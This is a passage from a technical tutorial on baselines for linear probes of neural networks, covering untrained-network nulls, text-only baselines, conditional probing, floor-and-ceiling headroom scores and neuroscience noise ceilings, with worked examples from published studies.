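Random weights scramble the input but lose very little of it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that even before training, a decoder-only transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, produces different hidden states at the last token for two different prompts with probability one. The proof treats the distance between the two hidden states as a function of the weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that random initialization has probability zero of choosing. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different hidden states.

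The theorem guarantees only that the hidden states differ, but a linear probe needs them to differ in a way that a linear boundary can detect. Random layers often make this possible too, because they add many new combinations of the inputs. As the previous section explained, no straight line can separate labels that alternate around the corners of a square. Suppose a layer keeps both coordinates and adds one unit with arbitrary weights, *u* = max(0, 0.7*x*₁ + 0.4*x*₂ − 0.5).

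| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *u* | Label | 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 5*u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is a linear readout of the three numbers and matches the label exactly. Nobody chose the unit's weights with the label in mind. A transformer layer has thousands of such units, so a probe can often find a useful combination of them.

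An untrained language model gives each token a random vector, which is the same wherever the token occurs, and attention mixes the vectors of earlier tokens into later ones. A probe at the full stop can therefore learn to detect "not". In the dataset where negated statements are mostly false, it could reach about 80% accuracy from that word alone. On a balanced dataset with new cities and countries, it should score about 50%, because an untrained network has no information about which cities are in which countries.

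### Early results with recurrent networks

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, probed encoders, networks that turn a sentence into one vector. Their untrained encoders had random weights on top of pretrained word vectors. These are some of the accuracies for a recurrent encoder, with the plain average of the word vectors for comparison:

| Property | Average of word vectors | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained to translate into French |
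|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| One word replaced by an odd one | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Which word from a list occurs | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |

Chance is 50% in the first four rows and close to zero in the last. Averaging discards word order, so the untrained encoder's 20-point lead on swapped words must come from its architecture. Conneau and colleagues suggest that repeated multiplication by a random matrix marks each word's position. They could not explain the result for replaced words, where position alone shouldn't help. Training also made words from the list much harder to identify, with the probe's accuracy 30 points lower on the translation encoder than on the untrained one.

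Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found out how an untrained network can do so well at part-of-speech tagging. They varied the number of labelled sentences used to train the probe, a network with one layer of 1,000 units. The table gives accuracies for the best recurrent layer of each network and for a lookup table that assigns each word its most frequent tag.

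| Share of the probe's training sentences | Untrained network | Best trained language model | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.8 | 97.0 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

With all the data, the untrained network was about three points behind. With 1% of the data, it was 20 points behind and below the lookup table. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was recognising neighbouring words in the untrained hidden states and memorising which tags went with which combinations. They therefore trained probes to name the neighbouring words, and probes on the untrained network beat those on every trained network. The untrained network's high tagging score needed many labels because the probe itself had to learn most of the mapping from words to tags. It is worth repeating the comparison with less probe data, since a single dataset size can hide a large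 difference. Description length also reveals the difference. Voita and Titov found much longer codes when they replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices.

In the untrained network, tagging accuracy was also higher at the first recurrent layer (93.8%) than at the second (90.3%). Trained translation models show the same pattern, which researchers had attributed to learning. Changes in accuracy with depth can therefore come from the architecture, so a graph of accuracy by layer should include a curve for an untrained network.

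### Random networks as a null distribution

One untrained network gives a baseline but no measure of how much the baseline varies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after the 2009 salmon scan, turns the comparison into a hypothesis test:

1. Run the whole probing analysis on the trained network and record the score.
2. Draw new random weights, run the same inputs through the new network and repeat the analysis with the real labels.
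3. Do this for *B* random networks.
4. Calculate the p-value as in a permutation test, with the random networks' scores in place of the shuffled ones.

Unlike shuffling the labels, randomising the network preserves the link between labels and inputs, so the null scores include whatever the probe can get from the wording and the architecture. As with shuffles, the number of random networks limits how small the p-value can get.

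Regularization and layer choice should not favor one network over another. If a random network's activations are ten times smaller than the trained network's, the probe needs weights ten times larger to make the same predictions, and the penalty α‖*w*‖² is a hundred times larger. The researcher should therefore rescale the activations or choose α separately for each network. The researcher should also compare the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each random one.

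All the networks receive the same inputs, so the test's p-value accounts for variation in the random weights but not in the choice of statements. If the null scores vary little, a tiny gain can be highly significant and still depend on the particular statements in the dataset. The researcher should also report the size of the gain, with a confidence interval from resampling the statements.

### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

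*The Dead Salmons* applies the test to three probing tasks, each with ten-fold cross-validation and 100 random networks. For the first task, sentiment in film reviews, the probes received BERT's hidden states for 1,000 sentences, averaged over the tokens of each sentence. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than random guessing, but the test did not distinguish any layer from the random networks.

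Averaging probably explains much of this. An average of fixed random vectors works like a word count, and a linear probe can learn from its labels that "awful" usually appears in negative reviews. BERT's advantage grew towards the later layers, and a larger dataset might have made it significant, so the result doesn't show that a random network represents sentiment as well as BERT does.

The part-of-speech probes labelled single tokens in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers were significantly better than the random networks. They beat the random networks by a much smaller margin than they beat a majority-class baseline.

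The third task uses data from *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, in which Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained ridge regression probes on hidden states from Llama-2 and Pythia models. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of 39,585 places from the hidden state at the last token of each place's name. In Llama-2-70b they reached an *R*² of 0.91 on held-out places, but their error more than doubled for countries missing from the training data.

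*The Dead Salmons* probed Pythia-160m, a far smaller model, and averaged the activations over all the tokens in a name. Its random networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, but had random weights everywhere else. The embeddings alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45. This is plausible because the words in a place name often hint at its region, a cue that the next section measures from the text. Random layers lowered the *R*² to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. In the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

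Training therefore made location easier to read from Pythia's layers, but most of what the probe could read was already in the embeddings. The number of standard deviations is so large mainly because the random networks differed so little from one another. The experiment does not show how much of the 0.91 in Llama-2-70b comes from embeddings, since that model has over 400 times as many parameters.

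### Choosing what to randomise

A researcher should choose a null that matches the claim being tested. If the embeddings in the place experiment had been random too, the experiment would have tested a different claim. The null scores would probably have been lower, and it would have been easy to credit Pythia's layers with geographic information already in the embeddings.

| Null network | What it keeps from training | Question |
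|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Nothing | Did training make the property easier to read? |
| Embeddings kept, other weights random | Token vectors | Did the layers above the embeddings add anything? |
| One block of layers reset | All the other blocks | Does this block contribute? |
| Early checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | When in training did the property become readable? |

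A baseline that keeps the trained embeddings and randomizes the other weights is demanding, because random layers can compute a surprising amount from suitable inputs. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the input and output embeddings of transformers and left all other weights random. These networks learned a range of tasks and could produce grammatical, though mostly nonsensical, text. The baseline in a probing study is less powerful, because its embeddings were not trained to suit the random layers.

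Even a network with all its weights random can be built in different ways. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared several random baselines for sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many components that are rarely active, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. One baseline used Pythia's actual weights from before training. Another used new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. The second gave results closer to the trained model's, which makes it the stricter baseline. Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the weights matters because it controls how activations grow from layer to layer.

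They also ran the trained model on noise, replacing each occurrence of a token with a new random vector, and the interpretability scores fell close to chance. The same control checks the pipeline in a probing study, because a probe given no information about the words should do no better than it could from cues such as sentence length.

Resetting a single block disturbs every later one, because the later blocks receive inputs unlike any in training. A drop in accuracy at the end of the network may reflect this disturbance, so it is safer to compare scores immediately after the reset block.

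Probing early checkpoints shows when a property becomes readable, but the comparison also needs a baseline. *Probing Across Time* (2021), which follows the language model RoBERTa through training, gives each word type a random vector and trains a linear classifier on those vectors to measure what a probe can do by memorising words. Conneau and colleagues also tracked their translation encoders during training. Sentence length became harder to read, while accuracy on replaced words hardly changed, which fits the untrained encoder's high score on that task.

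### Random projections of trained activations

Multiplying a trained network's activations by a random matrix gives a very different comparison from randomising the network itself. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* used such a matrix to compress each hidden state to 64 numbers, then trained the same kind of probe on the result. The paper correctly describes this as a comparison with compressed activations. Each of the 64 numbers is a weighted sum of trained activations, so it still carries information the network learned, and the probe's accuracy is not a chance level even though the matrix is random.

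Let *δ* be the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements, and let the entries of the matrix *R* be independent with mean 0 and variance 1/64. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert R^\top \delta\rVert^2 = \lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

On average, the projection preserves the squared distance between the two classes. If its entries are normally distributed, the standard deviation around that average is only 18%. But the projection also squeezes the noise from all 4,096 directions into 64, which makes the noise harder for a probe to avoid. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, a gap of eight standard deviations between the classes shrinks to about one, and the best possible accuracy falls from almost 100% to 69%. If most of the noise lies in a few directions, accuracy falls less. The projected score therefore depends on how the network arranges the property and its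 noise, and can lie anywhere between chance and the original score. Only the paper's shuffled-label probes estimated chance, and they scored close to 50%.

Conneau and colleagues described their untrained encoders as random projections of word vectors. These encoders are a legitimate baseline for measuring what a trained encoder adds to those vectors.

*The Dead Salmons* also lists random rotations of the activations among its possible nulls. These can't test a linear probe with a penalty on squared weights. If a matrix *Q* rotates every hidden state *h*, a probe with weights *Qw* makes the same predictions as a probe with weights *w* on the original states, since (*Qw*)·(*Qh*) = *w*·*h*, and has the same penalty. Rotations are useful for testing claims about single activations, such as the claim that a particular neuron responds to latitude.

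### The gain over a random network

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) applies linear probes to SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules step by step, in a version trained to make them drug-like. The probes could read drug-likeness and ten other properties from the network's activations. They scored essentially the same on an untrained network with the same architecture, and even for drug-likeness, which training had rewarded, the two scores were within 0.005 of each other. A S and colleagues conclude that the probes' success reflects the architecture and the description of the atoms in the input rather than anything the network learned.

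A match with the untrained network doesn't show that the information is absent. SynFlowNet's activations contain information about drug-likeness, and a chemist could use the probe to predict it. *The Dead Salmons* accepts this point for parts of speech, which a probe can still read from the layers of BERT that failed the test. But it argues that the trained model's gain over the random network is what matters, because a comparison with guessing doesn't separate what the model computed from what was already in the input.

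The gain over an untrained network matters for claims about learning or computation, but held-out accuracy is enough to show that a property is readable. A lack of gain doesn't show that the network learned nothing about the property. SynFlowNet, for example, may have learned to use drug-likeness to choose its next step without making it any easier for a linear probe to read.

Training often produces a clear gain. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) tested probes on 247 tasks about the grammatical forms of words and found that, on average, they did significantly worse on a randomly initialised model than on a trained one. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) used network activations to predict recordings from electrodes in the brain. Every trained network predicted the recordings better than its untrained counterpart,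 with an average difference in correlation of 0.107.

Subtracting the baseline can still considerably change how a result is interpreted. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for interpretable features in small groups of activations, using a score whose chance level is 0.5.

| Model | Untrained | Trained | Lead over chance | Gain over untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0.301 | 0.193 |
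| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0.263 | 0.160 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 0.344 | 0.165 |

Probes on untrained networks reached more than a third of the trained networks' lead over chance for Qwen and Gemma, and slightly more than half for Mistral. Mistral's trained network has the largest lead over chance, but Qwen's has the largest gain over its untrained version. The study used only one random network per model, so it can't show whether this difference in ranking is reliable.

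When the untrained network's accuracy is already close to 100%, there is little room for any gain, so a small gain can still be significant. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment with all the data, training raised tagging accuracy by only 3.2 points, but that removed about half of the untrained network's errors. A negative gain doesn't necessarily mean that training failed. Training the translation encoder made individual words harder to identify but made the number of the subject easier to read.

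A probe can also do better on a trained network than on random ones because the trained network learned to represent a confounding variable. In the earlier example of false statements about obscure countries, a trained language model may represent how rare a name is, which an untrained one could not have learned. A probe that detects rare names would then do better on the trained model even if it detected nothing about truth.

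## Comparing with what the input alone predicts

A text-only baseline measures how well the input predicts the property without the network. The researcher trains an ordinary classifier on simple features of the input, such as which words it contains, using the same labels and folds as the probe. If this classifier scores as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the network computed the property. An untrained network is a poor substitute for this baseline, because its random layers can make a cue that is obvious in the text hard for a probe to detect.

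### Building a text-only baseline

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a typical baseline for probes that detect unsafe prompts. Each prompt becomes a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary. A word's number is higher the more often it occurs in the prompt, and lower if it occurs in most prompts, a weighting known as TF-IDF. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word. The researchers tried three sets of n-grams (sequences of words or characters): single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, and sequences of three to five characters. They also tried length alone. They chose the character sequences as the baseline because those did best.

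Kazei also uses features such as question length, the number of capitalised words and whether the question mentions a year. Kazei counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both the majority-class score and the text classifier, and reports how far the score of the probe's best layer exceeds that of the strongest baseline. The researcher should choose both the layer and the baseline without using the test set.

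When the probe's lead over the text classifier is small, the researcher should compare the two example by example. Suppose both are right on 900 of 1,000 statements, only the probe is right on another 40, and only the text classifier is right on another 15. Their accuracies are 94.0% and 91.5%, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. But the difference in accuracy comes entirely from the 55 statements that exactly one of them gets right, and the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 1.1 to 3.9 points, which excludes zero.

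*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how the choice of test data can widen the gap between a probe's accuracy and that of predictions from the text alone. The probes predict whether a request to an AI assistant needs outside information, whether it needs any processing, and whether it changes something in the world. A prediction counts as correct only if all three parts are right. The probes were tested on ordinary requests and on requests with misleading wording. One misleading request gives the number of cables listed in a report titled "Current Stock", then asks for that number. The title suggests that the assistant needs to check live inventory, but the request already contains the answer.

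| | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Best of three text classifiers | 86.0% | 38.6% |

The probe's lead over these classifiers grew from 8 points to 22, so it must be using something they lack. But its own score fell by 34 points, which suggests that it also relied on the misleading wording, though less than they did.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a similar advantage. A TF-IDF classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets. This is a good reason to prefer the probe as a monitor. If the two had scored the same, the developers could have used the text classifier, which doesn't require reading activations.

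In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether language models can tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones. Probes and a word n-gram classifier both separated the two kinds well, but the models' own answers did not. The n-gram result weakens any claim that the models had worked out who wrote the texts. It also shows that the texts contained enough information for a correct answer, so missing information can't explain the models' mistakes.

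### Conditional probing

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can mislead if the two carry different information. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 words have only one possible part of speech, the other 100 have two, and a layer encodes the part of speech of only those 100. A baseline given only the word's identity gets the 900 right and gets half of the others right by guessing, scoring 95%. A probe on the layer gets the 100 right and has to guess the 900. If a quarter of those guesses are correct, it scores 32.5%. The difference is −62.5 points, even though the layer encodes exactly the information the baseline lacks.

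In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues solve this by giving the probe both sources at once. With *B* for the baseline features, *φ*(*X*) for the hidden state and square brackets for joining two lists of numbers, the conditional score is

$$\text{Perf}([B;\,\phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B;\,0])$$

Perf is the performance of a newly trained probe on held-out data. The zeros stand in for the missing hidden state. In the example, the probe with both sources scores 100%, so the layer adds 5 points.

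Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to test whether the first layer of ELMo seems better at parts of speech only because words are easier to identify there, a question control tasks had left open. They took ELMo's context-free word vectors as the baseline and measured each layer's contribution in bits, as the reduction in the probe's average log loss. For coarse parts of speech, the first layer contributed 0.20 bits and the second 0.16 with simple subtraction, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 with conditional probing. Easier word identification therefore seems to explain about half of the first layer's lead. In RoBERTa, information about parts of speech appeared to fade in the later layers under simple subtraction, but conditional probing showed that the part not already in the word vectors lasted much deeper into the network.

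The baseline can also use n-grams as features, but combining thousands of them with thousands of activations makes overfitting more likely. The combined probe can then score slightly below the baseline alone, even though its input contains more information.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Conditional probing measures how much the activations add, but not how much they could have added. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg therefore compares each probe score with two reference points. The floor is the best score possible from a declared set of simple features, *O*. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input, *I*. For a numerical target *T*, they are

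$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

Each formula gives the *R*² of a perfect predictor with that information, since Var(*T* | *O*) is the uncertainty about the target that remains once *O* is known. The ceiling minus the floor is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

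$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Accuracy can replace *R*² when the target is a category. In the dataset where most negated statements are false, detecting "not" gives a floor of 80%. If the ceiling is 100%, a truth probe that is 95% accurate recovers 15 of the 20 available points, or 75%. The floor raises the score that the probe has to beat without changing the activations, whereas confound regression would subtract the effect of "not" from them.

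Garg applied this to scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, which laboratories measure by counting copies of each gene's RNA in each cell. The counts differ between cells partly because sequencing catches only some of the RNA, and partly because the cells themselves differ. Both sources of variation affect the probe's target, which is a measure of how precisely a gene's average activity can be estimated from a group of cells. The floor uses only the depth of sequencing in each cell. The ceiling adds the counts, from which a predictor can estimate how much the cells differ. Garg calculated the targets from one half of the cells and took all the inputs from the other half, so that the ceiling could not simply recompute its target.

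| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | Probe's *R*² | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10k human | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 57% |
| 20k donors | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 52% |
| 40k lung | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 47% |
| 40k breast | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 28% |

For the first two datasets, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.81-0.60}{0.97-0.60} = 0.57, \qquad \frac{0.57-0.13}{0.97-0.13} = 0.52$$

In both datasets, scGPT recovers about half of what sequencing depth alone leaves unpredicted. Its raw score is much higher in the first dataset because sequencing depth predicts most of the target there.

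The normalised score tends to underestimate what the network adds to *O*, because the probe scores lower if the network has discarded something in *O*. Conditional probing avoids this by giving the probe *O* as well as the hidden states.

### Two ways for headroom to vanish

A probe can show that a network inferred something only if there is headroom between the floor and the ceiling. Suppose the target depends on *O* and on a hidden variable *Z*, which the network has to infer from further evidence *X*. Headroom can disappear because the target hardly depends on *Z*, which raises the floor to the ceiling. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity. For instance, if every false statement contained "not" and no true one did, the floor would be 100%. Headroom can also disappear because *X* reveals almost nothing about *Z*, which lowers the ceiling to the floor. This is weak identification. If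 the statements were about unrecorded coin tosses, for example, even a perfect reader of the text could only guess.

Garg proves a limit on the headroom Δ for each case:

$$\Delta \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[L(O)^2\,\text{Var}(Z \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)}, \qquad \Delta \le \frac{M^2\, I(X;Z \mid O)}{2\,\text{Var}(T)}$$

*L*(*O*) is the most the target can change per unit change in *Z*, and *M* is the most it can change in total. *I*(*X*;*Z* | *O*) is the information, in nats, that the evidence gives about *Z* beyond what *O* gives (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose *T* has a variance of 1. The headroom is then at most 0.04 if *Z* has a variance of 4 given *O* and *L*(*O*) is 0.1, or if *M* is 2 and the evidence gives only 0.02 nats.

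Garg trained small transformers on simulated data to estimate an effect by combining the results of 32 studies. Each study has an estimate and a sampling variance σᵢ², which is larger for smaller studies. The true effects also differ between studies, with a variance τ² that is not in the network's input. The ideal weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so a network that weights the studies well has to infer τ² from the spread of the estimates. The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. Garg set the floor by predicting this target from the sampling variances alone, and the ceiling by predicting it from both the variances and the estimates.

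Garg then changed the data to raise sampling variance from 31% to 71% of a typical study's total variance. Because the data were simulated, the floor and ceiling could be calculated exactly.

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Probe's *R*² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Headroom recovered | 78% | 82% |

The raw score fell by more than a third because the noisier estimates contained less information about τ², which lowered the ceiling. The probe recovered about the same share of what was left, so the drop isn't evidence that the network's representation failed. Similarly, when Garg probed for τ² itself, the raw score fell from 0.64 to 0.34, while the recovered share went from 84% to 85%. Conditional probing would have been misleading here, because with linear probes throughout, the gain from adding the activations fell from 0.58 to 0.31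 even though it was about 95% of the headroom both times.

The network's predictions got worse on the shifted data. Their error on the original data was within 3% of that of an ideal estimator that knows τ², but the largest network's error on the shifted data was about twice the ideal estimator's. Some of that gap is unavoidable because τ² is harder to infer from the shifted data.

### Four published claims against a text floor

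Garg also calculated floors for four well-known sets of probing results on language models, using only the published inputs, labels and splits, so the calculation doesn't require access to the model. The ceiling is exactly 1 for the board game in the second set. Where the ceiling is unknown, as it is for the others, Garg set it to 1, the highest possible value, which can only lower a positive normalised score.

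The floor for the geographic probes of Gurnee and Tegmark came from sequences of two to four characters in the place names.

| Places | Floor from spelling | *R*², Llama-2-7B | *R*², Llama-2-70B | Headroom recovered, 7B and 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70%, 77% |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63%, 75% |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17%, 4% |

Spelling reveals a lot about location because names in one language have similar letter patterns, and some of the inputs, such as "Iowa's Dallas County", mention the state. For the world dataset, spelling predicts location better than the average of Pythia's token embeddings did in the previous section (0.61 against about 0.45), although the two studies split the data differently. The Llama probes still recover most of the headroom, so the claim that these models represent geography on a world scale is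 well supported. The New York result is not, because the larger model's score is within the floor's confidence interval (0.29 to 0.37) and the smaller model's score is below it. A classifier that uses borough names and numbers in the text does about as well as the better probe. Gurnee and Tegmark's own test is consistent with this, since their probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs missing from the training data.

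Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc flips any opposing discs in a line between it and another disc of the player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without telling it the rules or the shape of the board. They chose Othello because it is simpler than chess but has far too many possible games to memorise. They trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes were 88% to 98% accurate, and linear ones were 76% to 79% accurate.

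Garg's baseline uses who last placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but ignores flips. It is about 80% accurate, compared with 46% for chance. When Garg retrained the probes, the linear probe for disc colour scored 74%, no better than the baseline. The nonlinear probe scored 89%, which closes 45% of the gap between the baseline and 100%. That 45% is probably too low, because Garg used less training data than Li and colleagues, whose best score of 98% would close about 90% of the gap.

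The linear probe's result depends heavily on how the discs are labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg labelled each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). With these labels, Garg's linear probe scored 99% over a floor of 81%, recovering 92% of the headroom. The network therefore keeps track of flips. A linear probe can't convert "mine" into "black", because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, the same pattern as the labels that alternate around the corners of a square. When Garg gave a linear probe both the disc placements and the activations, the activations added nothing for the colours (a change of −0.001) but 0.18 for "mine" and "theirs".

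In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models and matched their features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples. They consider this much stronger evidence that such models learn the board. A baseline that predicts the board from disc placement alone would help to show how much of that accuracy depends on flips.

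The third claim is that language models have a linear "truth direction". In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark trained probes on sets of simple true and false statements. Garg's floor, which used n-grams of the statements, was close to chance on most of the datasets, but it reached 99% and 97% on two about which of two numbers is larger or smaller. N-grams can predict these labels because, for example, a statement containing "larger than ninety-eight" is nearly always false if no number in the dataset exceeds ninety-nine. A high probe score within those two datasets is therefore poor evidence that the model represents truth.

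Testing a probe on a different kind of statement is more informative, because the cues in the wording no longer help.

| Training statements | Test statements | Text floor | Probe, Llama-2-13B | Probe, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller numbers | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities, plain only | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
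| Larger numbers only | Smaller numbers | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the probes use something beyond wording. In the last two, cues from the training set predict the wrong labels on the test set, so the text classifier falls well below chance and the normalised score no longer makes sense. The probes also did badly in most of these cases. The 13B probe scored 7% on smaller numbers, as one would expect if it had learned whether the first number is larger, which makes a statement true in one dataset and false in the other.

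The fourth claim is that Llama-2-Chat-13B builds an internal picture of its user. Chen, Wu and colleagues made this claim in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), based on probes they trained to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations. They used conversations in which language models played users with given attributes.

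| Attribute | Floor from n-grams | Probe after the model is asked about the user | Probe at the end of the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% | 95% |

The text classifier does about as well as the probes. Its accuracy barely changes when it is given only the user's turns, so the cues are in what the simulated users wrote. Some of these cues are specific to the model that generated the conversations. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones generated by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status.

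The high input-only baseline doesn't rule out that Llama-2-Chat infers its user's attributes. A probe would score close to 98% on these conversations whether the model infers a user's age or only retains the words that reveal it. A better test would use conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

### Choosing a floor and guessing a ceiling

The conclusion can depend on the choice of baseline. For the linear probe on Othello colours, Garg tried three nested sets of features.

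| Features in the floor | Floor | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 62% | 33% |
| The above, plus the last four moves and the distance to the last one | 66% | 24% |
| The above, plus who last played each square and when | 80% | −30% |

The probe seems to show that the network computes part of the board when its score is compared with the first floor, but not when it is compared with the third. Both figures are valid because they measure different things, but a researcher who chooses the floor after seeing the probe's score can choose whichever one supports the conclusion they want. Garg therefore recommends declaring the floor in advance, and reporting several nested floors if there is no obvious choice. The choice sometimes makes little difference. When Garg probed a network for the energies of electrons in molecules, the recovered share for one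 of the energies stayed between 69% and 71% across four increasingly detailed floors.

Even the strictest floor reflects only the features included in it. A heuristic that guessed some of the flips would raise the floor for Othello, and Garg's probes would then recover less of the headroom. The floor also depends on the classifier. On the richest Othello features, a linear classifier scored 76% and a more flexible one scored 80%. A classifier too weak to make full use of the features lowers the floor, which makes the probe look better.

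Text floors raise a further difficulty, because the text contains everything the network received. Anyone who knows where Paris is can locate it from the name alone. By the formal definition, a floor from the complete text would equal the ceiling, leaving no headroom. In practice, Garg measures how much a classifier can learn from the text using only the probe's training labels. The gap above that floor reflects what the network contributes from its own training or by computation. This comparison is sensible, but the floor depends on the number of labelled examples and usually rises with more of them. A baseline built on another pretrained network, such as the sentence embeddings among Choo and colleagues' baselines, measures something different because it also draws on what that other network learned in training.

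Uncertainty about the ceiling directly affects the normalised score. With a probe score of 0.81 and a floor of 0.60, the normalised score is 53% if the ceiling is 1 and 84% if it is 0.85. An estimated ceiling is usually too low, because no real classifier extracts everything from the input. An estimated floor is too low for the same reason, and both errors inflate the normalised score.

When there is little headroom, normalising greatly magnifies small differences in accuracy. One of the user-attribute probes, for education, was about four points below the floor, and its normalised score was −117%. It is then better to compare the probe's accuracy directly with the floor, as Garg does.

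### Noise ceilings in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have long used a different kind of ceiling for encoding models, which predict brain responses from a stimulus. The brain responds a little differently each time it receives the same stimulus, and the scanner adds noise of its own, so even a perfect model of the stimulus can't predict a recording exactly. The noise ceiling is the highest score that such a model could get. If the response has a repeatable part with variance σ<sub>s</sub>² and noise with variance σ<sub>η</sub>², the highest possible correlation with the average of *n* repeats is

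$$\text{noise ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\eta^2/n}}$$

With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, the ceiling is 0.58 for two repeats and 0.85 for ten. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) estimated the ceiling from ten repeats of one story and divided each model's correlation by it. In some voxels, the correlation exceeded the estimated ceiling by chance, giving a ratio above 1.

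If there are only two repeats, researchers can estimate the ceiling from the correlation *r* between them, as √(2*r*/(1 + *r*)). *TRIBE* (2025), a model that predicts brain responses to films, used two films that each participant had watched twice. Its average normalised correlation was 0.54. The share of variance is the square of the correlation, so the model captured about 29% of the explainable variance, not the 54% that the paper reports.

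Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, found that the usual estimates of the noise ceiling are often too low, particularly when the repeats come from different people. Each person's brain mixes the same signals differently, and the estimators treat these differences as noise. A model fitted separately to each person can predict some of these differences, so it may appear to reach or exceed the ceiling. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, they recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the score divided by that bound, capped at 1. For a raw correlation of 0.40 and a bound of 0.50, the interval would be 0.40 to 0.80. A probing study with an uncertain ceiling could report the same kind of interval.

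A noise ceiling exists because the same stimulus produces different responses, whereas an artificial network normally produces the same activations every time it processes the same input. Garg's ceiling instead depends on how well the input determines the label, though noise in the labels can still lower it. If annotators mislabelled a random 10% of true and false statements, no probe could be expected to match more than 90% of the labels on new statements.

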